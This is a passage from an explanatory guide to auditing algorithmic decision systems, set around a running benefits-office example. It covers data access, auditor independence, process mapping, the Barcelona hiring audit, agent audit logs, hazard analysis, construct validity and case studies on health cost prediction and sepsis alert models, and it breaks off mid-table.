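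Noisy totals did much better. The method, called differential privacy, protects individuals by adding a random amount to each count, and a setting called ε controls how much. In these experiments the average change to a count was 1/ε, so at ε = 0.05 counts were off by 20 people on average. Zaccour and colleagues found this setting good enough for samples above 5,000, but a sample of 1,000 needed an ε of about 0.5, which gives an average error of 2. The benefits office flags 100 claims a month from people born in the country. If noise moved that count by 20 in either direction, claimants born abroad would appear 3.3 or 5 times as likely to be flagged, when the true figure is 4.

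An auditor can measure a gap from totals but needs individual records to look for its causes. When Zaccour and colleagues' simulated auditors had no predictions from the model and had to build a copy of it, they needed much more data, about 160% more in the parole case.

These experiments probably understate the difficulty. Zaccour and colleagues studied one problem at a time, and their data included everyone's race and true outcome. The benefits office records an outcome only for the 500 claims it investigates, and some of those outcomes are wrong.

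### Ways of getting in

Auditors usually get the widest access, including to staff, when the organisation invites them, but the organisation sets the terms. At AstraZeneca, for instance, the business chose which projects the auditors examined.

Public auditors and regulators may be able to demand records, and even limited records can be enough. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the tax administration's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The institute had no access to the model, only tables of right and wrong predictions for different groups, but its analysis still served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. Zaccour and colleagues note that many regulators with the power to audit algorithms lack the resources to do so and tend to investigate in other ways.

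Anyone can file a freedom-of-information request, but these requests generally cover only public bodies, and the requester has to know which records exist. The news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain individual scores from COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to predict reoffending. Its 2016 audit compared those scores with what people went on to do. Critics later suspected that the data lacked some of the model's inputs, which might have altered the disparities ProPublica measured.

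When a request fails, a court can compel disclosure if somebody has a case to bring. Researchers obtained individual records on the US immigration enforcement agency's risk tool through court orders, and could then compare the tool's effects on people with different vulnerabilities.

People can also donate their own data. If a hundred claimants each requested their file and passed it on, the charity would have real inputs and decisions without needing the office's agreement. But people who feel wronged are more likely to take part, so donated files are better for learning how a mistake happens than for estimating how common it is.

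### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act creates two further routes to access, but they cover only very large platforms and search engines, so they wouldn't help anyone audit a benefits office. The European Commission can designate a service as very large if 10% of the EU population visit it each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and, as a search engine, ChatGPT.

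The first route is for researchers studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections or to children. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish media regulator, tells them to ask the platform directly for publicly accessible data. For internal data, they need approval from a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, show that they need it, and publish their results free of charge.

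No application for internal data had been approved by 16 September 2026, when Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, gave a talk on the subject. Bruns (2026) summarises it in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Regulators send applications back for several rounds of changes, and a study of three platforms needs three applications. Researchers also have to guess what data a company holds, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are superficial. Access to public data has had problems too. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to meet its duties on transparency and researcher access, and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

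The other route is an annual compliance audit by an outside firm. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accountancy firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

The Act forbids advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. For Meta's platforms, EY interpreted this as knowing the age that users had given. For YouTube, EY wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how the company sorts minors from adults, but gave no method or error rate. EY reached a positive conclusion in each case.

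KPMG was more open about what it couldn't establish. When TikTok users changed their recommendation settings, KPMG could not confirm that the recommendations changed appropriately throughout the period, because it didn't have enough evidence on all the changes to the system. It therefore gave TikTok a negative conclusion on that point. A reader who compared only the verdicts could mistake KPMG's openness for evidence that TikTok is a worse platform. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may contain methods that the public ones omit.

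### When the answer is no

Some public bodies refuse access. The Dutch government would not allow a technical audit of SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. The British government stopped using a visa algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge, but never released further information about it. Some suppliers also refuse, as one did in the Barcelona hiring audit.

If a request is refused, the auditor should record in the findings what they asked for, when, who refused, the reason given and which question remains open. The auditor should also find out whether the office is withholding the model's logic or has never had it. If the contract prevents the office from learning why its system flags people, the office can't explain those flags to claimants either.

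When some records are missing, the auditor can sometimes still work out the range the result must fall in. The audit plan for the benefits office allowed up to 10 rejected findings in a random sample of 100. Suppose the office hands over only 80 of those files, and the reviewers reject 16. The total for the full sample must then be between 16, if the office was right in all 20 missing cases, and 36, if it was wrong in all of them, so the office fails the test either way.

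If the reviewers had rejected 4 of the 80, the total could be anywhere from 4 to 24, and the auditor would have to call the result inconclusive. Scaling up from the 80 files to get a total of 5 would be a mistake, because the office may have held back the worst ones.

The remaining option is to test the system from outside. In 2023 the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net audited the family allowance fund's fraud model without being able to query it. The group built a copy from what it knew of the model and ran invented profiles of typical claimants through the copy. Zaccour and colleagues warn that a copy based on poor information is likely to mislead, so an auditor who builds one should publish the assumptions behind it.

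Online platforms are easier to test, because auditors can use sock-puppet accounts. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never left a comment. For 34% of the videos shown to these accounts, the platform's explanation was "You commented on similar videos". An auditor relying on the company's explanations would not have known that these were false.

Outside testing has legal risks. The German group AlgorithmWatch abandoned a study of Instagram under pressure from its owner, Meta. Sending invented claims to a benefits office could amount to fraud, so the auditor would need permission or a test copy of the system.

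### Who pays and who may publish

Cen and Alur classify auditors by who hires them. Internal auditors work for the organisation being audited, external auditors are independent firms that it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and charities, have no obligations to it.

Verma and colleagues point out that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits and that outsiders don't find them credible. Third-party auditors choose their own questions and can usually publish, but they may have to work from whatever data they can get, which weakens their evidence and makes the result easy for the organisation to dismiss.

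External auditors get better access, but they depend on the client for their fee. The Digital Services Act audits follow this model, and Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which an auditor's dependence on a platform biases the findings. The four reports they examined can't establish that this happened. KPMG reported that it lacked evidence even though its client was also the company it audited, so the fee doesn't determine the result. But a firm that wants to keep a client has little reason to look hard for problems when a vague test is enough.

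The Act lets one firm audit the same company for up to ten consecutive years, which is long enough for the two to become comfortable with each other. Other proposals include rotating auditors more often and having the state pay them. Casper and colleagues point to American financial auditing, where the law sets rules on conflicts of interest and public agencies enforce them.

The contract for the benefits office audit can remove some of the pressure on the auditor. It should set a fee that doesn't depend on the result, let the auditor draw the sample, and commit both sides to a publication date. Before publication, the office may correct factual errors and remove personal details, but it shouldn't be able to delete a finding or the list of requests it refused. The same terms should apply if the charity pays, since it may be just as disappointed if the audit finds that the office was right.

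## Mapping the system and following decisions through it

Once the records arrive, the auditor can draw a map of every stage from first contact to final result. The organisation's own flowchart is a useful start, but it describes how the process ought to run, so the auditor should compare it with the logs and watch staff at work. For each stage, the auditor writes down who or what decides, on what information, what the organisation logs, and who goes no further. For the benefits office, the map might look like this:

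| Stage | Who or what decides | Information used | What the office logs | Who goes no further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The claimant | The form and its guidance notes | Finished claims | People who give up on the form |
| Scoring | The vendor's model | The claim file on that day | The score | Nobody |
| Flagging | The office's rule | The month's scores | The flag | 9,500 claims |
| Investigation | An investigator | The file, the flag and an interview | The finding and a short reason | 200 people recorded as owing nothing |
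| Recovery | The debt team | The finding | Repayments | People who repay and never appeal |
| Appeal | A panel | The file and the claimant's evidence | The ruling, in a separate database | Nobody, as this is the last stage |

The last column is the easiest to neglect, because databases seldom include records of people who dropped out. An audit that starts with the 10,000 finished claims can't show whether the form puts off people who read little English. The charity may know of such people, or the web form may have saved their drafts.

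The letters X to Z help label the stages of the decision chain, but a real process usually goes through the chain more than once. For example, the investigator's finding is a decision at one stage and input data for the debt team at the next.

The auditor then follows individual cases through the map. A random sample of 100 claims would contain only about five flagged ones, so it's better to sample each group separately, for example 40 flagged claims, 40 unflagged claims and 20 appeals. For each case, the auditor puts every dated record in order and works out what triggered each step. If a claimant's letter about suspended payments is dated before the investigator opened the file, software probably sent it, and the map is missing a stage.

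The auditor can learn how the process works from case files, but needs group totals to see how many people each stage affects. For each group of claimants, the auditor counts how many enter a stage, how many leave the process there and how many continue to the next stage. The number who enter should equal the number who leave plus the number who continue. If the model flags 500 claims and investigators open 480 cases, the auditor has to find out what happened to the other 20.

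### Where to draw the boundary

A map could go back almost indefinitely, to the vendor's training data or the law on benefits. A workable rule is to include a stage if changing it could change the result the audit question is about. If the question is whether claimants wrongly lose money, a company that supplies data on their savings belongs on the map. The map ends when the result is final, which may be months after the investigator's decision, when the time limit for appeals runs out. If a supplier refuses access, its stage stays on the map with the gap marked.

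The right level of detail for the map depends partly on the auditor's access. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a content moderation service, which looks like one component from outside but contains a model, filters and review queues. A stage is worth splitting if its parts could have different effects or different people would have to fix them.

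The auditor can stop tracing cases when new ones no longer reveal new steps. If a step occurs in 10% of cases, a random sample of 30 has about a 4% chance of missing it (0.9³⁰). For a step that occurs in 1% of cases, the auditor would need about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it, so interviews and complaints are better ways to find rare steps.

### The Barcelona hiring audit

Galdón-Clavell mapped a hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which matches registered jobseekers with employers' vacancies. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send each employer a shortlist.

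| Stage | Who or what decides | What the agency lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy arrives | Employer | A procedure for checking the requirements for discrimination |
| 2. An analyst takes the vacancy | Agency | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Choice of keywords | Analyst | Any record of the keywords |
| 4. Search | Analyst's filters and TalentClue's software | The platform's ranking method, and a record of the filters |
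| 5. Search results | TalentClue's software | Any record of who the search left out |
| 6. Shortlist | Analyst | Reasons for including or rejecting people |
| 7. Interviews and hiring | Employer | Systematic data on what happened |

The filters include sex and age, so an analyst could search only for men under 40 and leave no record of having done so.

The data consist of about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs a candidate with a vacancy and gives the stage the candidate reached. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. An auditor who checked only these totals would have found nothing to report. The shortlists were less equal:

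| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The ratios for mid-salary and full-time jobs are below the 0.80 warning level. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those on shortlists, while in healthcare their share rose by 4.9 percentage points. Their share did not change significantly in 15 of the 20 sectors. Women's profiles matched vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average.

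Nobody over 55 appears in the data, although people aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The overall gap in shortlisting between women and men narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of either year alone would have been a poor guide to the other.

### How gaps combine

Small gaps at several stages can add up to a large one. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women enter a hiring process with three stages, and at each stage women get through 0.90 times as often as men:

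| After | Men left | Women left | Ratio for this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shortlist | 200 | 162 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Hiring | 100 | 73 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Each stage has a ratio of 0.90 and passes a 0.80 test, but the whole process fails it because the ratios multiply (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.73). In a process with seven stages, each would need a ratio of about 0.97 to keep the overall figure at 0.80.

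This is a weakness of rules that cover only the automated tool, such as New York City's law on hiring software. Galdón-Clavell cites research in which only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit under that law, and 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.80. These figures don't show that the law misses the disparities it targets, although Galdón-Clavell treats them as evidence that it does. Employers with bad results may not have posted them, and some of the tools may be fair.

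Gaps at different stages can also cancel out. The Barcelona totals imply that registered women were hired about 0.93 times as often as registered men. If women were shortlisted 0.80 times as often as men overall, shortlisted women would have been hired about 1.17 times as often as shortlisted men. One possible reason is that analysts set a higher bar for women, so the women they shortlisted were stronger candidates. But this calculation relies on hiring data that the agency didn't collect systematically.

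### How well the Barcelona findings hold up

Galdón-Clavell argues that the near-equal totals hide the disparities in shortlisting, but the totals run from registration to hiring, while the ratios cover shortlisting alone. The shortlisting totals show a gap even without a breakdown by salary or hours. The hiring totals are also weaker evidence of equality than they appear. A drop of 1.7 percentage points in women's share would be statistically significant with more than about 3,300 hires, so the null result may only mean that there were too few hires to detect a difference.

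Another problem is that the entries are pairs, not people, so one candidate may account for dozens of them, while standard significance tests treat each entry as independent. A common correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of entries per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 to 1. Suppose the mid-salary comparison covers 50,000 entries for each sex. Without the correction, the gap is about 11.5 standard errors, and anything above 2 usually counts as significant. With 20 entries per person and a ρ of 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large, but the gap is still nearly 7 standard errors, so repeated entries for the same people probably don't explain it.

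The finding on non-binary candidates is much less secure. Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of their entries, compared with 11.89% for men, but there were only 285 entries, which would be about 14 people at 20 entries each. In the audit, none of them was forwarded to an employer. But even for Spanish candidates, the forwarding rate was only 0.518%, and at that rate 285 independent entries would produce no forwarded candidates about 23% of the time. Galdón-Clavell presents the finding as indicative rather than conclusive.

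Competition for particular vacancies could create a gap even if analysts treated everyone alike. Suppose they shortlist 5% of candidates for popular vacancies and 12% for the rest, with the same rates for women and men. If 70% of women's entries and 35% of men's are for popular vacancies, the overall shortlisting rates are 7.1% for women and 9.55% for men, a ratio of 0.74. The audit breaks the data down by sector, salary and hours, but a better test would compare women and men considered for the same vacancy. Galdón-Clavell rules out candidates' preferences as an explanation for the full-time gap because analysts do the matching. But one of the audit's charts groups salaries by the "role applied to", and jobseekers presumably have some say in what their profiles contain.

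The data also lack candidates' skills and experience, so the audit cannot compare equally qualified people. Education may explain part of the gap. Analysts shortlisted people with higher education about 40% less often than high-school graduates, and women made up 58% to 62% of several of the more educated groups. Such a pattern could still be unfair to women, but it would need a different remedy from a preference for men among analysts. Galdón-Clavell accepts that the data cannot separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts.

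Some of the audit's figures don't match. Men's overall shortlisting rate of 11.89% is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the bands must leave out many entries with a higher rate. The audit also lists 242 people in the non-EU group and a forwarding rate of 0.077%. Forwarding even one of 242 people would give a rate of 0.41%, so the two figures must refer to different things.

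The missing over-55s may well be an artefact of the data. Barcelona Activa's employment plan, *Pla d'Actuació per l'Ocupació 2019*, prioritises long-term unemployed people over 45 and reports that 53.6% of the city's registered unemployed were over 44. The city council, Ajuntament de Barcelona, describes the typical participant in its Làbora job-placement programme as a woman over 45. In a press note on its job information points, Barcelona Activa (2021) reported that 39% of the people it saw were aged 25 to 39 and 41% were 40 to 54, so the remaining 20% were under 25 or over 54.

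These are different services, so they don't prove that older people were on TalentClue. But even with discrimination, a few older people would normally get through. Their complete absence over five years, starting at the edge of an age band, looks more like someone applied a cut-off when extracting the data. Galdón-Clavell lists this as one possible explanation, and anyone with access to the original database could check it by looking up birth years.

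The map also starts with the employer's vacancy, so it leaves out how jobseekers are referred before that stage. According to the press note, the information points had referred 29% of visitors to personal careers advice and only 6% to job offers. If staff sent older people to advice more often than younger people, that would be a filter before the first of the seven stages.

The gap narrowed partly because overall shortlisting rates fell from about 18% to about 9%. If women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same, halving the rates would also have halved the gap, from 6.5 points to about 3.25. It fell below 1.3 points, so women's relative position did improve, though by less than the raw figures suggest. The audit can't establish whether analysts became fairer or the mix of jobs and candidates changed.

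An EU research project funded the work, but Galdón-Clavell also has a commercial interest in its conclusions. Her OECD speaker profile, *Gemma Galdon-Clavell*, describes the "Algorithmic Audit" as the flagship product of Eticas, the firm she runs. According to Mozilla, the firm also has software that automates monitoring. The audit recommends continuous monitoring with support from outside providers. It's reasonable to check more than once when the gap changes, but the study didn't test whether continuous monitoring works better than, say, an annual check.

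### Systems with several suppliers

In Barcelona the stages came in a fixed order, with one outside supplier, but many newer systems combine models, databases and filters from several companies. Neumann and Singh use "cascade" for the way effects build up as one component's output feeds into the next.

Their example is an imaginary company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work. An outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis, another model writes a suitable reply, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. This can happen without any component malfunctioning. The classifier may have correctly detected that the combined material looked alarming.

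Each company in such a chain typically sees and controls only its own part. The classifier's supplier may not know that the employee wrote only three words, and the company may not know how the classifier defines a crisis. The employee sees only the reply. Publishing the model's weights wouldn't solve this, since the software around the model can remain closed. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) explains that if harm comes from a combination no party designed, victims may have nobody to hold accountable.

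Testing each component separately can miss problems that arise when components work together. Suppose testers send 1,000 harmless messages to the chatbot, and 10 lead to a crisis report. Adding message history alone raises this to 20, and making the classifier more sensitive alone raises it to 30. If the two changes acted independently, together they would produce about 40 reports. If they produce 150, most of the increase comes from the combination. Ten components that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, so an auditor might first test the 45 pairs, beginning with those that appear in real complaints.

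Neumann and Singh recommend research on how behaviour changes with a system's configuration. They explain why cascades are hard to see, but they haven't measured one in a working system, so they can't say how common cascades are.

### Following an AI agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a language model with software that lets it plan a step, act, observe the result and repeat. Because an agent's route can differ each time, the auditor can't draw a complete map in advance and has to reconstruct the route for each case from the logs, then count how often each route occurs.

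The logs therefore have to preserve the order of events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that harm comes from a sequence of actions, including what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked and which human it consulted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a format for linking these actions. Each entry has one number for the whole job, one for the task, and one for the task from which it was requested. It also identifies both agents and records their permissions, the time and the outcome.

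Suppose the benefits office lets an agent handle flagged claims, and a claimant's payments stop. A simplified log might contain:

| Task | Requested by | Agent | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Office's agent | Review the flagged claim | Completed |
| 2 | Task 1 | Data supplier's agent | Look up the claimant's savings | Completed |
| 3 | Task 1 | Payment agent | Suspend payments | Completed |

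The auditor can work back from the suspension to the review, and from there to the savings lookup. But the auditor can't tell from the log that the supplier's agent returned the savings of another person with the same name without also seeing the content of each request and reply. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes a standard card on which a system's developers state what it records. The example on the card includes every tool call with its full arguments, output, time and policy decision. A dashboard that shows only prompts and tool names could leave out human approvals or the identity of whoever made the request.

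The auditor also needs to know how the system was set up when it made the decision. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank has to establish which version of the model was running, with which prompt template and settings, and who had approved them. This information is often scattered across configuration files, development tools and emails. In their other example, a clinic's software drafts visit notes, and some patients' follow-up care is late. Investigators need to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with hardly any edits. Ojewale and colleagues have built free software for keeping such records, but both cases are hypothetical and don't show how well the records would serve a real investigation.

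Even a detailed log may not include the outcome an audit is about. "Completed" means only that the payment agent suspended the payments, whether or not the claimant owed anything. An auditor can connect the action to its result only if each entry includes the claim number and the office uses the same number for appeals and repayments. Tamper-evident logs also help by making later changes detectable, but they can't fix errors or omissions that were there from the start.

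Keeping the trail intact is harder when agents belong to different organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this job to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. An open environment may have no such operator, and the trail may stop where the office's agent contacts someone else's.

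The benefits office can avoid some of this through its contract with the data supplier, which could require the supplier's logs to include the office's job number and be kept until the time for appeals has passed. Without those logs, the auditor could still compare the reply the office received with the claimant's bank statements. That might show that the reply was wrong, but not why the supplier's agent gave it.

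### Mapping what could go wrong

Tracing cases finds only failures that have already happened. To find failures that haven't happened yet, safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). According to *E-LENS* (2025), analysts first name the losses that the people involved would consider unacceptable, which can include a loss of fairness. They identify hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses, and draw the system as a hierarchy of control. They then look for control actions that would create a hazard and scenarios that could cause those actions.

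At the benefits office, one loss would be that a claimant who owes nothing can't pay the rent. The hazard is that payments remain suspended without a valid finding of overpayment. One unsafe control action would be failing to restart payments after a successful appeal. An analyst can use the stage map to see how this could happen before it affects anyone. The appeal panel records its rulings in a separate database, and if the payment software doesn't read that database, a claimant could win an appeal and still receive nothing.

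Older methods such as Failure Mode and Effect Analysis examine how each part could fail. STPA also covers cases where every part works as designed but the parts interact badly, as in the chatbot example. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying the method to the reliability of a service. They identified defects, and Google judged that doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for a modest amount of work, but it is the company's own judgement in hindsight, and it concerns the reliability of a service rather than decisions about people.

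*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to AI and applies it in three case studies. It reports that the method can detect potential sources of harm in both the development and the operation of AI systems. An important limit for a diagnostic audit is that the analysis doesn't establish how many claimants, if any, a failure has affected. To find out, the auditor of the benefits office can list every successful appeal from the past year and check when the payments restarted.

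## Checking whether the performance figures track real effects

The 60% hit rate at the benefits office is only useful if the 300 people whom staff record as overpaid each month really received too much. An auditor can test this figure, or any other that an organisation publishes about its system, in five steps:

1. Write down what the organisation uses the figure to show. The office uses it to show that six in ten people it investigates were overpaid.
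2. Find out how the organisation computes it, including who makes the records and when. The office counts an overpayment on the day an investigator records one.
3. Name the thing the figure stands for, which here is the number of people who received more than the rules allow.
4. Look for cases where the two come apart. A claimant who wins an appeal stays in the investigators' database as overpaid.
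5. Measure the gap by counting those cases, or by checking a random sample, and work out the figure again.

The office has never compared its findings with the appeal panel's rulings. Suppose the auditor matches the two by claim number and finds that the panel overturned 100 of a typical month's 300 findings. That leaves 200 overpayments from 500 investigations, so the hit rate falls from 60% to 40%. The auditor should count each overturned finding in the month it was originally made and leave out months where people can still appeal. Otherwise the latest months will look best because the panel hasn't ruled yet.

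Even 40% is uncertain, because many people never appeal. Suppose 150 of the 300 appealed and 100 of them won. The hit rate then depends on how many of the other 150 findings were wrong:

| Wrong findings among the 150 who didn't appeal | Wrong findings in total | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40% |
| One in five | 130 | 34% |
| Two in three, as among those who appealed | 200 | 20% |
| All | 250 | 10% |

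People who know they owe nothing have more reason to appeal, so the error rate among the rest is probably below two in three. But some people give up because they can't follow the letter or no longer have their bank statements. The true figure could also be above 40% if the panel overturned some correct findings because the office had lost the paperwork, or if investigators cleared people who had received too much.

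The auditor can narrow the range with a sample. Over a year, 1,800 findings go unappealed. If independent reviewers check 200 of them at random and reject 40, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 26%. That puts the hit rate between about 32% and 36%. The hit rate still leaves out any overpayments among the 9,500 unflagged claims, which no investigator has looked at.

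### Construct validity

These steps test what social scientists call **construct validity**, or how well a measure captures what its users take it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea to computational systems. Nobody can directly observe a construct such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, so people have to make assumptions to infer it from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in research on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between the construct and the measure.

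A measurement is the true value plus an error. If the errors are random and average zero, taking more measurements brings the average closer to the true value. If the errors tend to fall in one direction, more data makes the average more precise but doesn't correct it. The benefits office, for example, could average its hit rate over ten years and still get 60%.

A measure should also be reliable, meaning it gives the same result twice if nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They also cite a Human Rights Watch example from Universal Credit, a British benefit. The system measured a claimant's income over a rolling month that began when they applied. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.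 The developers could have found this problem by moving the start date and checking whether the measured income stayed the same.

Validity is harder to establish. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, which the auditor can apply to the hit rate:

| Aspect | Question | Check at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Exactly 60% every month would be suspicious |
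| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | See whether "overpaid" includes investigators' mistakes |
| Convergent | Does it agree with measures already shown to be valid? | Compare findings with those of independent reviewers |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | See whether the result depends on which investigator gets the file |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that went into neither the measure nor its definition? | See whether months with more findings lead to more money repaid |
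| Hypothesis | Does it fit what is already known? | Expect more overpayments where income changes often |
| Consequential | What happens because people use it? | Ask whether investigators feel pressure to find something |

Agreement between two measures can mislead if both have the same fault. COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, treats a new arrest as reoffending, although police arrest some innocent people and never catch some guilty ones. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but that agreement would not show whether any of the tools predict crimes. Jacobs and Wallach also stress that validity is a matter of degree, so an auditor should report what each check found instead of declaring a figure valid.

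Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the approach to generative AI, where the things people want to measure are often vaguer. They separate the argument over what a concept means from the argument over how to measure it. Suppose researchers want to know how often a chatbot demeans social groups. They would first list the patterns that count, such as comparing a group to animals, and only then write instructions for the people who will label the chatbot's output. Disabled people who know nothing about the software might point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational". The paper argues from examples and doesn't test whether evaluations designed this way are better.

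Others have since applied the same checks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses them to question the use of one language model to grade another's output, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses similar ones on a benchmark that compares models' answers with human survey responses. An organisation that reports its chatbot's quality using another chatbot's grades should therefore expect an auditor to ask how those grades compare with the judgement of the people it serves.

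### Cost in place of illness

American health systems use commercial prediction tools to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used tool, which affected millions of patients. It predicted the cost of a patient's care, and health systems used that prediction to measure how much care the patient needed.

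At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This fault couldn't show up in the tool's accuracy figures, because the tool predicted cost fairly well. If two patients are equally ill, but one's care costs $10,000 a year and the other's costs $6,000 because she can't get time off for appointments, a model that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the first patient higher. The researchers found the fault by taking patients with the same score and comparing their health, which the tool didn't predict.

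The 46.5% figure is a calculation of who would qualify, not a trial result. It relies on the programmes' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra help, which may not hold for every illness.

The benefits office can run a similar check. Of its 500 flagged claims, 400 come from people born abroad. Suppose the recorded hit rate is 60% both for them and for everyone else, but 92 of the 100 successful appeals come from people born abroad. Their corrected hit rate is then 148 out of 400, or 37%, compared with 52 out of 100, or 52%, for everyone else. The system would have looked fair on the recorded rates because investigators made more mistakes about people born abroad.

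### Sepsis alerts that came after the doctor

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model had a reported AUC above 0.80, but University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Much of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. Epic based its definition on the treatment and care patients received, while the researchers used diagnostic criteria from two federal health agencies, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). One of the researchers said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

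Timing matters because a doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics before the patient meets the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a correct alert by picking up the doctor's suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on 77,582 hospital stays, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They left out any scores that came after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

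| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had already placed the first order before the patient met the criteria.

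Some of the drop comes from having less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, which suggests that Epic's model did rely on the orders. The result also depends on treating a blood test as a sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. When the researchers counted only antibiotics and fluids, the AUC was 0.55, which is still poor. The study covered one medical centre, and Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients. The model could benefit patients even with low accuracy, but testing this requires a comparison with what would have happened without the alerts.

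Epic released a second version in 2022 that performs better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that it achieved AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. When the study counted only scores from before the doctors' first order, the AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. The median correct alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. The second version therefore seems to have largely fixed the main fault of the first, although more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

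False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The 60% excludes patients who met the criteria within their first hour in hospital and had no blood count yet, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of the sepsis cases there.

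How researchers count can matter as much as what they count. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one stay can produce hundreds. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays near Boston:

| Unit counted | Score used | AUC | Alerts that were right |
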